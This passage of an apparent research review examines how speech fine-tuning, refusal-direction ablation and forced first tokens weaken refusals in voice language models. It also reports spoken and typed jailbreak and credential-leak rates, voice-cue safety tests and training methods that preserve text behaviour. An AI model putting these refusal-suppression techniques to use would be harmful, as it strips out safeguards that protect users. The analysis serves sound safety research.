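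| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 2.9–32.7 | 87.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9–24.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2–12.3 | 37.7 |

The damage varied with both the data and the model. Kimi-Audio reached 71.2% after training on the multiple-choice questions, while Qwen2.5-Omni stayed below 2% after training on either those questions or the synthetic accents. The reasoning set barely changed either of the models trained on it. These results, like the fall in VITA-Audio's refusals after text-token DPO, show that training can weaken refusal even when the data contains no harmful answers.

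The models could still reason after fine-tuning. On a set of spoken reasoning puzzles, Kimi-Audio lost 5.3 points and Audio Flamingo 3 lost 4.0, while Qwen2.5-Omni gained 0.7. The models had evidently also kept the ability to refuse, since a system prompt telling them to decline harmful requests brought the compliance rate on AdvBench below 1% in the badly affected versions tested.

Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm but no longer acted on it. They infer this from the frozen encoders and the preserved reasoning, and did not directly test whether the backbone could still recognise harm. A frozen encoder keeps the sound features the same, but the backbone has to work out that a request is harmful, and training changed the backbone. The system prompt's success is better evidence, because a model has to recognise a harmful request to follow the prompt's instruction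 selectively. The researchers did not report how often the prompt also made the models refuse harmless requests.

They also suggest that text models, unlike audio models, don't show this split between detecting and refusing, because fine-tuning overwrites both. But when Zhao and colleagues trained text models to comply with harmful requests, the internal signal of harmfulness was almost unchanged, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves detection largely intact in text models too.

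Roh and colleagues measured how far the hidden states of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni lay along a refusal direction, computed from harmful requests that the original model had refused or answered. In the original models, this value rose sharply between layers 20 and 26. At layer 26 of Audio Flamingo 3, it fell from about 186 to 34 after one training run and to 8 after another. The model gave harmful answers 20.2% and 32.1% of the time after these runs, respectively.

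However, the signal is a poor guide to how often a model complies. Qwen2.5-Omni's signal fell by almost nine-tenths, from about 310 to 37, yet only 9.4% of its answers were harmful. The direction of its signal is also unreliable, because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests, so half of the comparison rests on a single prompt.

Training on the same questions as transcripts or as audio had different effects, even though both adjusted the same backbone. Audio Flamingo 3's rate of harmful answers to spoken requests fell to 2.1% after training on transcripts but rose to 20.2% after training on audio. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on transcripts (16.4%) than after training on audio (9.4%).

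### If refusal depends on shared layers

Most of the models in these two studies are unsuitable for testing refusal in speech output. Voxtral, Ultravox, DeSTA2.5 and the standard version of Audio Flamingo 3 produce only text. Qwen2.5-Omni can speak, but through a separate module. Kimi-Audio is the only single-stream voice model in either study, and neither measured its refusal direction.

If refusal in a single-stream model depends on layers that text and speech share, both outputs should gain or lose it together. This is plausible because the effect in Qwen2.5-Omni peaks about 60% of the way through the backbone, while text and speech in MOSS-Speech separate only for the last four of 36 layers. However, the last part of the rise that Roh and colleagues measured would fall after such a split, so training could still change the final layers for one output without changing those for the other.

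Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that in text models, removing a direction computed from English requests also weakened refusals in 13 other languages, even though refusals in those languages begin with different tokens. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai requests also worked across languages. But sharing a direction did not make the languages equally safe. Even with the direction intact, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Speech and text could likewise share a refusal direction while one of them activates it less.

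### If refusal depends on the first token

Refusal might instead depend on the token that opens the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B opened 99.5% of its refusals with "I", but only 1.7% of its other answers. When the answer format required a different first token, the model almost never refused, and its hidden states lay about as far along the refusal direction as they did for harmless requests. Disabling parts of the network that promoted the required token raised the probability of a refusal opener from under 1% to about 5%. The same intervention did not work in Qwen3-8B, so the causal evidence comes from one model.

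A speech token in the first position could have a similar effect because it reveals so little of the answer. It may contain only silence or the start of a vowel, such as the one that begins both "I can't help with that" and "I can show you." The comparison is limited because the format in the text experiment left no room to refuse, whereas a spoken answer can turn into a refusal after any opening.

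The risk that audio fine-tuning will weaken refusal should be smaller in models such as VITA-Audio and GLM-4-Voice, which can still begin a refusal with an ordinary text token, than in MOSS-Speech, whose spoken answers contain no text tokens. Moshi falls in between because its first text token is often padding.

This possibility needs its own test, which could be run on MOSS-Speech. Researchers could compute a refusal direction from prompts that ask for written answers, remove it from the shared layers, and count refusals in both written answers and full transcripts of spoken ones. If both counts fell, the shared layers would be the more likely explanation. If spoken refusals persisted, they would have to depend on something that the direction computed from text does not capture. Researchers could also leave the weights unchanged and check whether the direction is weaker just before a spoken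 answer than just before a written answer to the same request.

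## Refusals and safety advice in written and spoken answers

Most safety tests of voice models vary only the form of the request and grade written answers. Fewer tests grade spoken answers. OpenAI published one for GPT-4o, and a group led by Meta researchers published a related one for a model without safety training.

### Tests of spoken answers

GPT-4o uses a single neural network to take in and produce both text and speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) does not explain how the network arranges its tokens, so outsiders can't tell whether the model writes a text stream to guide its voice. To test refusals, OpenAI converted its written safety tests to synthetic speech, played them to the model and ran its usual text classifier on transcripts of the spoken answers. It then compared the results with those for the model's written answers to written prompts.

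In the main results, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech. It avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech. A second set of results has higher scores and equally small gaps between text and speech, with 99% and 100% for avoiding unsafe answers and 89% and 91% for avoiding refusals of harmless requests.

OpenAI concludes that the training that made its text output safer carried over to audio. The scores are consistent with that, but OpenAI also trained the model on example spoken answers and published no scores for a version with only the text training. Some of the spoken refusals may therefore come from the audio training. A separate filter transcribes conversations and blocks harmful content, and OpenAI does not say whether it was active during the tests. The safety gains in Moshi are better evidence that text training affects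 speech, because Wu and colleagues tested the model before and after that training.

Developers don't always aim for equal refusal rates in speech and text. OpenAI, for example, restricts erotic and violent content more tightly in speech because hearing it may affect people more than reading it.

Nguyen, Muller and colleagues at Meta published their model's design in *SPIRIT-LM*. They continued training the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on text, speech and sequences that switch between the two mid-sentence. Because the model only continues the passage it receives, they measured toxic language instead of refusals. Their prompts came from HolisticBias, a collection of sentences about demographic groups that tends to draw toxic text from language models. They counted a continuation as adding toxicity if it was more toxic than its prompt.

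The evaluation used two toxicity detectors. ETOX looks for toxic words in text or in a transcript of speech, while MuTox is a trained classifier that can also score audio. The table gives the share of continuations that added toxicity, with a cascade built on Llama 2 for comparison.

| System | ETOX, text to text (%) | ETOX, speech to speech (%) | MuTox, text to text (%) | MuTox, speech to speech (%) |
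|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-LM | 1.19 | 1.06 | 2.69 | 3.75 |
| Cascade | 1.22 | 1.17 | 2.63 | 2.70 |

As measured by the MuTox classifier, SPIRIT-LM added toxicity about one percentage point more often in speech than in text, while the cascade's rate was nearly the same in both. The same classifier scored the cascade's speech, so a general bias against audio is unlikely to explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the speech training data contained more toxic material than the text data. If they are right, the model learned from its speech data to add toxicity more often when speaking, and safe text would not guarantee safe speech.

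However, ETOX showed no such rise. MuTox may have detected hostile meanings that don't depend on particular words, or it may have reacted to the sound of the voice. The researchers ran some other tests on all four routes but tested toxicity only on these two, so it is unclear whether the increase came from hearing the prompt or from speaking the continuation.

### Harmful requests in text and speech

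*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) compared typed and spoken requests in English and Chinese. Its 22 tasks cover safety, fairness and privacy. In the first tier of tasks, the risk lies in the words, and each request comes as text, clean speech, and speech with varied speakers and background sounds. In the second tier, the words are harmless and the risk lies in who is speaking, how they sound or what is happening around them.

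The paper tested six models, two of them also in a thinking mode that reasons before answering. A text model judged the open-ended answers, and the paper reports no scores for the sound of the answers or for transcripts of them. The first-tier results are therefore best read as comparing written answers to written prompts with written answers to spoken prompts.

The table shows three of the first-tier tests. The refusal rates are for English, and the last column combines both languages. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. GPT-4o-Audio did not accept text-only requests.

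| Model | Harmful requests refused, typed / spoken (%) | Single-turn jailbreaks refused, typed / spoken (%) | Credentials leaked, typed / spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 / 98.5 | 78.0 / 63.3 | 66.8 / 62.9 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 / 94.3 | 22.5 / 45.6 | 81.2 / 74.9 |
| MiMo-Audio, thinking | 94.4 / 95.3 | 13.5 / 23.6 | 81.5 / 74.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 / 98.2 | 43.6 / 44.2 | 72.6 / 69.5 |
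| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 98.6 / 98.4 | 29.2 / 30.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – / 97.0 | – / 20.2 | – / 60.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 / 92.2 | 17.4 / 47.7 | 68.5 / 89.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 / 92.1 | 24.3 / 29.4 | 23.9 / 77.7 |

When plainly harmful requests were spoken instead of typed, the open models' refusal rates changed by no more than one point, and both Gemini models refused more often. The sharp drop in LLaMA-Omni's refusals when VoiceBench's requests were spoken is therefore not typical of newer models. The small gaps also fit the evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni relies on much the same refusal direction for typed and spoken requests.

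Every model except Kimi-Audio refused fewer than half of the jailbreaks, whether typed or spoken. Most models refused spoken jailbreaks more often than typed ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to give long, detailed answers to text but short refusals to speech. Some of the jailbreaks also rely on obfuscated wording, which may stop working when read aloud.

The results for credentials are quite different. In this test, the user includes a password, account number or similar secret in a request to repeat, format, check or save it, and the model is supposed to withhold it. Gemini-3-Pro leaked 23.9% of these secrets when users typed the request and 77.7% when they spoke it. Wang and colleagues conclude that text safeguards for credentials do not transfer reliably to speech, but their figures support this only for the two Gemini models. The open models leaked most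 of the secrets either way, and slightly fewer in response to speech. The standard is also debatable, because someone who asks for help formatting an account number may well own the account.

With spoken input, Gemini-3-Pro thus became more cautious about harmful requests but much less cautious about credentials. A single refusal rate can't show whether safety training as a whole carries over, since one kind of refusal may carry over while another doesn't. On clean English speech, Gemini-3-Flash detected sensitive credentials with 98.0% accuracy but leaked 88.8% of them, so a failure to recognise the secrets doesn't explain the leaks.

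Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, found larger differences between typed and spoken requests. They gave Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio 1,400 harmful prompts as text and in a single synthetic voice. Both models answer only in text, so the test did not cover spoken answers. The researchers counted only prompts that the model had understood, so that misheard requests would not be mistaken for safety failures. By their measure, safety was 22% worse with speech for Phi-4 and 31% worse for Qwen2-Audio. The size of these losses is uncertain, because the automated judge's safety labels matched a human's on only 68% of 50 sampled answers.

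Speech input doesn't consistently make answers more toxic. Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to spoken prompts than to typed ones, while Qwen2-Audio did the reverse. Aloufi and colleagues describe the differences as small and report only their direction.

Toxicity is also a poor measure of harmful help. Phi-4's unsafe answers about drug abuse had an average toxicity score of 1.1, compared with 34.5 for its unsafe answers to prompts involving hate speech. Yet it answered drug prompts unsafely more often, 13.3% of the time against 9.4%. A model can explain how to commit a crime in polite language, so the toxicity results for SPIRIT-LM are weak evidence of whether a model would give dangerous instructions aloud.

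### Risks that only the audio reveals

Some requests are safe from one speaker and unsafe from another. Wang and colleagues tested this in the second tier of their benchmark by using the same words with different voices and surroundings. For example, a child might ask how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech might ask for driving directions. The models received these requests as speech, with a general reminder that the speaker's voice and the background might matter.

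To find out why models failed, the researchers asked the models directly about each cue, such as whether the speaker was a child or an adult. They also gave the models the request with the cue in writing. An answer counted as safe only if it mentioned the cue and then gave a warning, declined or redirected the user.

| Cue | Model | Identified the cue when asked (%) | Safe answer, cue in audio (%) | Safe answer, cue in writing (%) |
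|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | Gemini-3-Pro | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| | Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 92.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
| Slurred speech | Gemini-3-Pro | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| | Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 81.6 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
| Angry voice | Gemini-3-Pro | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |
| | Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 48.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 |
| Child in the background | Gemini-3-Pro | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
| | Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 96.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 |
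| Other people within earshot | Gemini-3-Pro | 91.5 | 94.3 | 100.0 |
| | Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 77.0 | 50.3 | 72.0 |

Both models could usually recognise a child's voice, and both gave far more safe answers when the prompt stated in writing that the speaker was a child. Much of the failure therefore came from not using what they had heard. The gap between recognising a child and answering safely was widest in Qwen3-Omni without its thinking mode, which identified a child's voice 90.0% of the time but answered only 0.5% of the children's requests safely. The models often missed anger, however, and gave few safe answers even when told of it in writing.

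The scoring rule makes some models look less safe than they are. A cautious answer earned no credit if it did not mention the cue. Kimi-Audio gave a direct answer to only 17.5% of the angry speakers, but earned credit for just 1.3% of its answers because the rest were broken, off topic or too general.

The models also differed widely on the privacy test, in which the user raised a sensitive subject, such as a pregnancy or a layoff, while other people were talking nearby. In 91.5% of cases, GPT-4o-Audio answered as though the user were alone, and Qwen3-Omni (without thinking) did so in 85.5%. Gemini-3-Pro usually gave a warning, but in most English cases it then answered anyway.

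Targeted training can teach a refusal that depends on audio. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to decline requests to infer traits such as intelligence from a voice, and to hedge when asked about traits such as accent. After this training, it handled 84% of these requests correctly, up from 60%. When Wang and colleagues asked models to infer personal details from voice recordings, GPT-4o-Audio refused 44.7% of the time, while no other model refused more than 16.9%. The training had uneven effects, though. The model refused 98.0% of questions about income but only 10.6% of those about health.

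### Medical advice in voice apps

Safety includes giving advice as well as refusing requests. Someone who has been hurt may need to be told to see a doctor, even if they haven't asked. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok give that advice to a distressed person who speaks instead of typing.

The study used a single story of about 120 words. The speaker describes a quarrel over perfume that someone used without permission, which turns physical and ends with the speaker falling down the stairs and hurting their head. The researchers submitted the story 30 times to each company's text app and, as recordings, 30 times to each voice app. Coders marked whether each answer contained any of five elements. The study therefore compares written answers to written prompts with spoken answers to spoken prompts, based on the words of the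 answers and not on how they sounded.

| Content of the answer | Claude, text / voice | Gemini, text / voice | GPT, text / voice | Grok, text / voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get medical care | 30 / 25 | 30 / 25 | 30 / 21 | 30 / 10 |
| Expresses sympathy | 30 / 28 | 30 / 30 | 17 / 22 | 30 / 30 |
| Blames the other person | 21 / 5 | 29 / 1 | 7 / 2 | 30 / 5 |
| Advises keeping away from the other person | 3 / 3 | 26 / 1 | 23 / 11 | 21 / 1 |
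| Checks whether the user is safe or hurt | 23 / 22 | 28 / 8 | 4 / 15 | 0 / 4 |
| Median length (words) | 217 / 76 | 404 / 44 | 118 / 113 | 388 / 42 |

Every answer in the text apps told the user to seek medical care, but only 81 of the 120 answers in the voice apps did. Claude and Gemini each fell from 30 to 25, a drop that chance would equal or exceed about one time in twenty. Chance would produce the drops for GPT and Grok far less often. The voice apps mostly still expressed sympathy.

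The clearest loss is the medical advice. Under British guidance on head injuries, non-medical advisers should encourage anyone with concerns to seek immediate medical advice, however minor the injury seems. The value of the other elements depends on the situation. The speaker started the physical contact and never says how the two people are related, so blaming the other person or recommending separation could be a mistake.

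The coders were also fairly generous about what counted as medical advice. They included one of Grok's spoken answers because it said the bump and scrapes needed attention, although it then asked about ice and cleaning the elbow. With a stricter rule, the loss of medical advice in voice might have been even larger.

Lee and colleagues argue that brevity alone does not explain the loss, noting that GPT's spoken and written answers had almost the same median length. But GPT's spoken answers with medical advice had a median length of 140 words, compared with 26 for those without it. Because the advice was missing mainly from very short answers, the GPT results don't rule out brevity as a cause.

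The researchers also submitted the story through the companies' developer interfaces (APIs). They sent recordings to Gemini, GPT and Grok, but sent Claude a transcript and measurements of the speaker's voice because its API did not accept audio. All 30 of Gemini's API answers contained medical advice. Their median length was 45 words, and none exceeded 54. In the voice app, Gemini's median was 44 words and 25 answers contained advice. The API results show that a short answer has room for the advice, even though models leave it out more often when they are brief. The comparison is imperfect because the API and the app used different versions of Gemini.

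Some of the short spoken answers may have been the start of a longer exchange. GPT asked about the user's condition or safety in 15 voice answers, compared with 4 text answers, and might have recommended a doctor after hearing the user's reply. The study ended after one answer, so it can't show whether that advice would have come later. Even a delay could matter to someone with a head injury who stops listening after the first answer.

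Speaking an answer doesn't by itself seem to remove the advice to get medical care. OpenAI's API received the recordings and returned both speech and text, and all 30 of its answers included that advice. The difference between the API and the apps may come from how companies set up their voice apps, including any instructions to keep the conversation quick and natural. It may also come from the different models they used, or from the researchers reaching GPT's apps through an interface designed for tasks instead of ordinary chat.

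## Training methods that protect both outputs

Researchers have tried several ways to add or improve speech in a text model without losing what the backbone learned from text. Some methods keep the backbone's weights fixed or give speech its own weights. Others train the model to answer spoken questions as it answers written ones, or change the sound or timing of its answers while protecting their meaning. The researchers' tests mostly cover knowledge, reasoning and answer quality. Few cover refusals, although Chen and colleagues measured them when they combined SFT with text-token GRPO.

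### New layers in a frozen model

Speech training can't erase knowledge from weights that it doesn't change. Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026), in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, inserted new layers into two small text models and trained only those layers and the embeddings of the new speech tokens. They added six layers to the larger model, which had 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. Each new layer started as a copy of the layer before it, with its output weights set to zero, so at first it passed its input on unchanged. They trained the models to transcribe 48,000 hours of English speech, with no other text mixed in.

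The text scores below average eight benchmarks. The word error rates are for clear recordings and for harder ones.

| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model | Trainable parameters (billions) | Text score (%) | WER, clear / harder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 69.0 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.87 | 36.5 | 2.3 / 5.6 |
| LoRA | 0.66 | 33.4 | 3.2 / 7.1 |
| New layers, spread evenly | 0.66 | 60.8 | 2.4 / 5.5 |
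| New layers, upper half only | 0.66 | 66.4 | 2.9 / 6.3 |
| New layers designed for speech, spread evenly | 0.75 | 62.3 | 2.3 / 5.3 |

Random guessing would score about 34% on these benchmarks, so full fine-tuning and LoRA removed nearly all the ability the benchmarks measure. By contrast, Xiang and colleagues' LoRA models kept most of their backbones' text ability. Yano and colleagues used far larger LoRA matrices than usual, to match the number of trainable parameters in the new layers. They consider this favourable to LoRA, but with larger matrices, training can also override more of the original behaviour. Training only on transcription probably made the damage worse.

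Removing the new layers restores the original model exactly, including any refusal training, but it then can't handle speech. With the layers in place, the text score fell by 2.7 to 10.5 points, depending on their position. In a few printed examples, the model with the new layers could still translate or summarise a spoken sentence, while the fully fine-tuned model only repeated the word "in". Both models produce only text, and the researchers did not test refusals.

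### A frozen model that speaks

Ye and colleagues also froze the backbone, but their model answers in speech without generating a text stream. They used versions of Qwen3 with four and eight billion parameters and trained only the parts that convert between speech and the backbone's internal vectors. The main trained parts have about 100 to 150 million parameters, and training used 2,500 hours of speech.

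A frozen backbone can't adapt to speech tokens, so the tokens have to be designed to suit it. Ye and colleagues varied the frame rate from 50 frames a second down to about two, while holding the information rate at 600 bits a second. Spoken answers were most accurate at 4.17 frames a second, slightly above the average text rate of 3.32 tokens a second. At that frame rate, each frame carries 144 bits, which they split into twelve groups of twelve. A small two-layer network predicts all twelve groups at once. When they replaced it with a single linear layer, the error rate of synthesised speech on clear test sentences rose from 1.8% to 10.2%.

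To find out why a rate slightly above that of text worked best, they lengthened and shortened the embedding sequences of written questions. The four-billion-parameter backbone stayed above 50% on MMLU when the sequence was between 0.8 and 2.2 times its normal length, but accuracy dropped sharply below 0.8. At exactly the average text rate, fast speech would often give the backbone fewer tokens than the same words in writing.

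Accuracy also depended on which internal vectors the training aligned. Ye and colleagues trained the speech components to make the backbone's middle-layer states for a recording resemble those for its transcript. This raised spoken accuracy on Llama Questions from 23.3% to 30.7%. Applying the same objective to the input embeddings lowered accuracy to 21.7%.

The larger model averaged 23.0% on the three sets of factual questions that Zeng and colleagues used, while their fully trained model averaged 31.0% after training on the most interleaved data. Ye and colleagues say their smaller model beats Moshi on all three sets, but they report a higher score for Moshi on Web Questions, 9.2% to 7.9%. Freezing the backbone therefore preserves its written answers but doesn't make the same knowledge fully available in speech.

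The paper contains no safety test, although this model would suit one even better than MOSS-Speech, which also speaks without a text stream. Because this model's text weights are unchanged, any spoken refusals would have to come from the backbone's text training or from examples of refusals in the speech data. Researchers could remove those examples.

### Separate experts for text and speech

Another approach changes the backbone but steers speech into a small part of it. *DeepTalk* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *DeepOmni*, starts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model whose layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token.

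They looked for experts that text rarely used. If an expert handles a share $E^A$ of the speech tokens and a share $E^T$ of the text tokens, its score as a candidate for speech is

$$
E^A\left(1-E^T\right)
$$

A hypothetical expert that handles 30% of speech tokens and 5% of text tokens would score 0.285. One that handles 40% of speech tokens and 60% of text tokens would score 0.16, because making it an audio expert would disrupt much more of the text. Six of the 66 experts became audio experts, 58 became text experts and two remained shared. The researchers trained the audio and text experts separately, then trained all the experts together on spoken conversations.

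The table compares the average text scores of several voice models with those of their original text models. All the voice models except Qwen2.5-Omni generate speech within the backbone.

| Voice model | Original model's average (%) | Voice model's average (%) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 64.1 | 35.7 | 44.3 |
| LUCY | 70.5 | 51.4 | 27.1 |
| Mini-Omni | 33.0 | 24.2 | 26.7 |
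| Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.6 | 68.9 | 6.5 |
| DeepTalk | 53.1 | 50.2 | 5.5 |

DeepTalk lost about as little as a model with a separate speech module. GLM-4-Voice's loss may be slightly larger than the table shows, because the twelve scores printed for its original model average 67.6%, which would make the loss 47%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate experts, because Shao and colleagues also trained DeepTalk's text experts on more than 300,000 mathematics examples, which probably helped preserve its written mathematics.

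A better comparison is with a version that starts from the same original model but adds six new audio experts instead of reassigning old ones. On spoken factual questions, that version averaged 31.1% when answering in text and 26.5% when answering in speech, while DeepTalk scored 46.9% and 36.8%. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the new experts disturbing how the router distributes tokens. They did not report scores on written questions for the version with added experts.

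Separating text and audio experts could also keep good behaviour from carrying over from text to speech. If preference training on written conversations mainly updates the text experts, and the router sends spoken conversations to the audio experts, refusals learned in writing may affect speech less. The attention layers and shared experts would still carry over some of the effect. This is a conjecture, because Shao and colleagues did not test refusals or apply preference training to the text.

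DeepTalk has a safeguard against this at the decoding stage. For each request, it generates a text-only answer alongside an answer in text and speech, and replaces the second answer's text tokens with those of the first. If the text-only answer is a refusal, the speech is generated from the refusal's words. This protects the words even if the audio experts haven't learned to refuse, but it requires generating two answers at once. DeepTalk still produced its first audio in 0.34 seconds, excluding network delay. A test with the substitution switched off would show how much of a written refusal carries over to speech without it.

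### Rewarding answers that match written-input ones

A developer can also let the weights change and control the answers instead. In the work that introduced the Modality Recovery Rate (MRR), Wang and colleagues used GRPO to make answers to spoken questions resemble answers to the same questions in writing. For each question, the model gives four answers to the written version and four to the spoken one. An answer to the spoken version earns the reward

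$$
R=R_{\text{acc}}+0.5\,R_{\text{fmt}}+R_{\text{rep}}+R_{\text{beh}}
$$

The first two terms reward a correct answer and the required format. The other two compare the answer to the spoken version with a correct answer to the written version. $R_{\text{rep}}$ measures how similar the model's hidden states are for the two answers across its layers, and $R_{\text{beh}}$ measures how similar the two texts are according to a separate embedding model. Answers to the written version are scored on only the first two terms, so they can improve without imitating another answer.

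GRPO normally compares each answer with the whole group, but here it compares answers to spoken questions only with one another. Suppose answers to the written version of a question score 1.4 on average and answers to the spoken version score 0.9. If GRPO compared them all together, the overall average would be 1.15, and training would discourage an answer to the spoken version that scored 1.1. Compared only with other answers to the spoken version, that answer is above average, so training encourages it.

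The table gives results for the model built on Phi-4, averaged over two sets of multiple-choice questions. All answers are written.

| Training | Spoken questions (%) | Written questions (%) | MRR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 78.1 | 79.6 |
| None, prompted to reason step by step | 70.1 | 78.5 | 88.3 |
| SFT | 72.5 | 79.2 | 91.4 |
| DPO | 75.4 | 83.1 | 95.0 |
| GRPO on written questions only | 76.9 | 83.8 | 96.9 |
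| GRPO on both, accuracy and format only | 73.2 | 81.0 | 92.2 |
| Adding hidden-state similarity | 75.8 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| Adding answer similarity | 78.7 | 83.6 | 99.2 |
| Adding both | 79.6 | 83.6 | 100.3 |

Training on written questions alone carried over fully to spoken ones. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on written questions and 6.8 on spoken ones, compared with the untrained model prompted to reason step by step. Training on written questions alone also beat training on both written and spoken questions with the same reward. Adding the similarity rewards then raised accuracy on spoken questions by 2.7 points and left accuracy on written questions about the same.

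On Qwen2.5-Omni, the similarity rewards helped much less. Ordinary GRPO reached 77.1% on spoken questions, adding answer similarity raised this to 77.7%, and using both similarity rewards lowered it to 76.8%. These differences are small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that forcing the hidden states to match is too rigid for an already extensively trained model. In the same comparison, AlignChat, which keeps the Qwen2.5 backbone frozen, scored 77.6%, so reinforcement learning isn't the only way to close most of the input gap.

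The training used 9,953 questions and took about 55 hours for Qwen2.5-Omni and 35 for the Phi-4 model, on four or eight data-centre GPUs. The similarity rewards required only 4.4% more compute than ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues did not test spoken answers or refusals. To extend the method to harmful requests, a developer could count refusal as the correct answer and reward the model for treating a spoken request as it treats the written one. The model would already need to respond well to written requests, because it would also learn to copy any tendency to refuse harmless ones.

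### Learning from a frozen text teacher

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's predictions. In *Hello-Chat*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2026) used the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a frozen teacher for a voice model built from the same weights. They converted written instructions to synthetic speech, then gave the speech to the voice model and the text to the teacher. They trained the voice model to minimise the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, along with the usual next-token loss.

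They also mixed in text throughout training. Text made up half of the 288 billion tokens in the main stage of continued pretraining, and the later conversational training combined 6 million dialogues with 12 million text examples. A smaller developer might struggle to afford this, and any benefit could come from the text as much as from the teacher.

Hou and colleagues say their experiments show that the combination preserves reasoning, but they publish no scores without distillation and don't compare the model with the original on written questions. On spoken questions with written answers, GPT-5 rated the model 7.68, slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, which both received 7.41. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a distillation method built on the Qwen2.5 backbone scored 72.9% on spoken questions. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 71.3% before Wang and colleagues trained it and 76.8% afterward.

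When told to answer "yes" whatever the recording contained, the model complied 100% of the time and Kimi-Audio 22% of the time. Hou and colleagues present this as a sign of reliability in safety-critical settings, but it shows that the model follows instructions, and a safe model would sometimes have to refuse them. They did not test refusals. The results are also weak evidence about whether distillation would protect a backbone that generates speech tokens itself, because *Hello-Chat* has a separate Talker.

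### Preferences about sound with the words held fixed

Preference training on speech tokens can worsen the content of answers when the preferred and rejected replies differ in both words and sound. Arora and colleagues avoided this by collecting separate pairs for each quality they wanted to improve: 51,100 for meaning, 32,000 for sound quality, 61,000 for intelligibility and 21,600 for emotion. The meaning pairs train only the text, and in the other pairs both replies have the same text.

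Because the model writes its reply before speaking it, the text terms in the DPO loss cancel when the preferred and rejected replies have the same text. Training on such a pair therefore can't directly make any wording more or less likely, but it can still affect wording indirectly because text and speech share weights.

The second row below covers separate models, each trained on one kind of pair, and each figure comes from the model trained for that measure. The last two rows each describe a single model. Emotion rank ranks systems by how closely their emotion matches that of human speech, and lower is better.

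| Preference pairs | Answer rating (out of 10) | Predicted sound quality (out of 5) | Text-speech WER (%) | Emotion rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1 | 2.29 |
| One kind only | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
| Meaning, sound and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0 | – |
| All four kinds | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7 | 3.00 |

Joint training kept nearly all of the gain in answer quality and improved the sound. It also matched the voice to the text better than training on intelligibility alone did. However, emotional expression got worse. Arora and colleagues suspect that the judge of meaning gave higher scores to safer, more generic replies, which left less room for expression.

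The paper gives no answer ratings for models trained on sound alone, so it is unclear how much the pairs about meaning protected the answers. Holding the words fixed may have been enough to protect them. The researchers also applied the framework to a duplex model, which listens and speaks in short alternating blocks. They used the sum of the log-probabilities of a reply's blocks in the DPO loss. The average answer rating rose only from 5.95 to 6.00, but perplexity fell from 42.3 to 25.0, so the replies became much more predictable to a language model. The researchers did not test safety on either model.

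### Turn-taking and answer quality

Training a model to speak at the right moment can make its answers worse, as it did when Hsiao and colleagues rewarded Moshi only for timing. *HiPLEX* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that training on timing alone improved timing but lowered judged quality.

*Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* describes a training method that combines rewards for timing with a language model's score for the quality of the response. The paper reports that this score keeps meaning from declining, and that turn-taking improved in both Moshi and PersonaPlex, a model based on Moshi with adjustable voices and roles.

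Other researchers have since tested the released PersonaPlex checkpoints. The table gives Full-Duplex-Bench results from *DiffuPlex* (2026) and *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (2026) for the checkpoints before and after the reinforcement learning.

| Measure | *DiffuPlex*, before / after | *Controlling Backchannels*, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over during a user's pause, synthetic speech (%) | 30.7 / 29.9 | 48.2 / 32.8 |
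| Responds when the user's turn ends (%) | 94.1 / 100 | 95.8 / 95.0 |
| Delay in responding (seconds) | 0.285 / 0.124 | 0.219 / 0.079 |
| Responds after an interruption (%) | 93.0 / 99.5 | 94.0 / 100 |
| Delay after an interruption (seconds) | 0.218 / 0.281 | 0.271 / 0.187 |
| Answer rating after an interruption (out of 5) | 4.33 / 4.29 | – |

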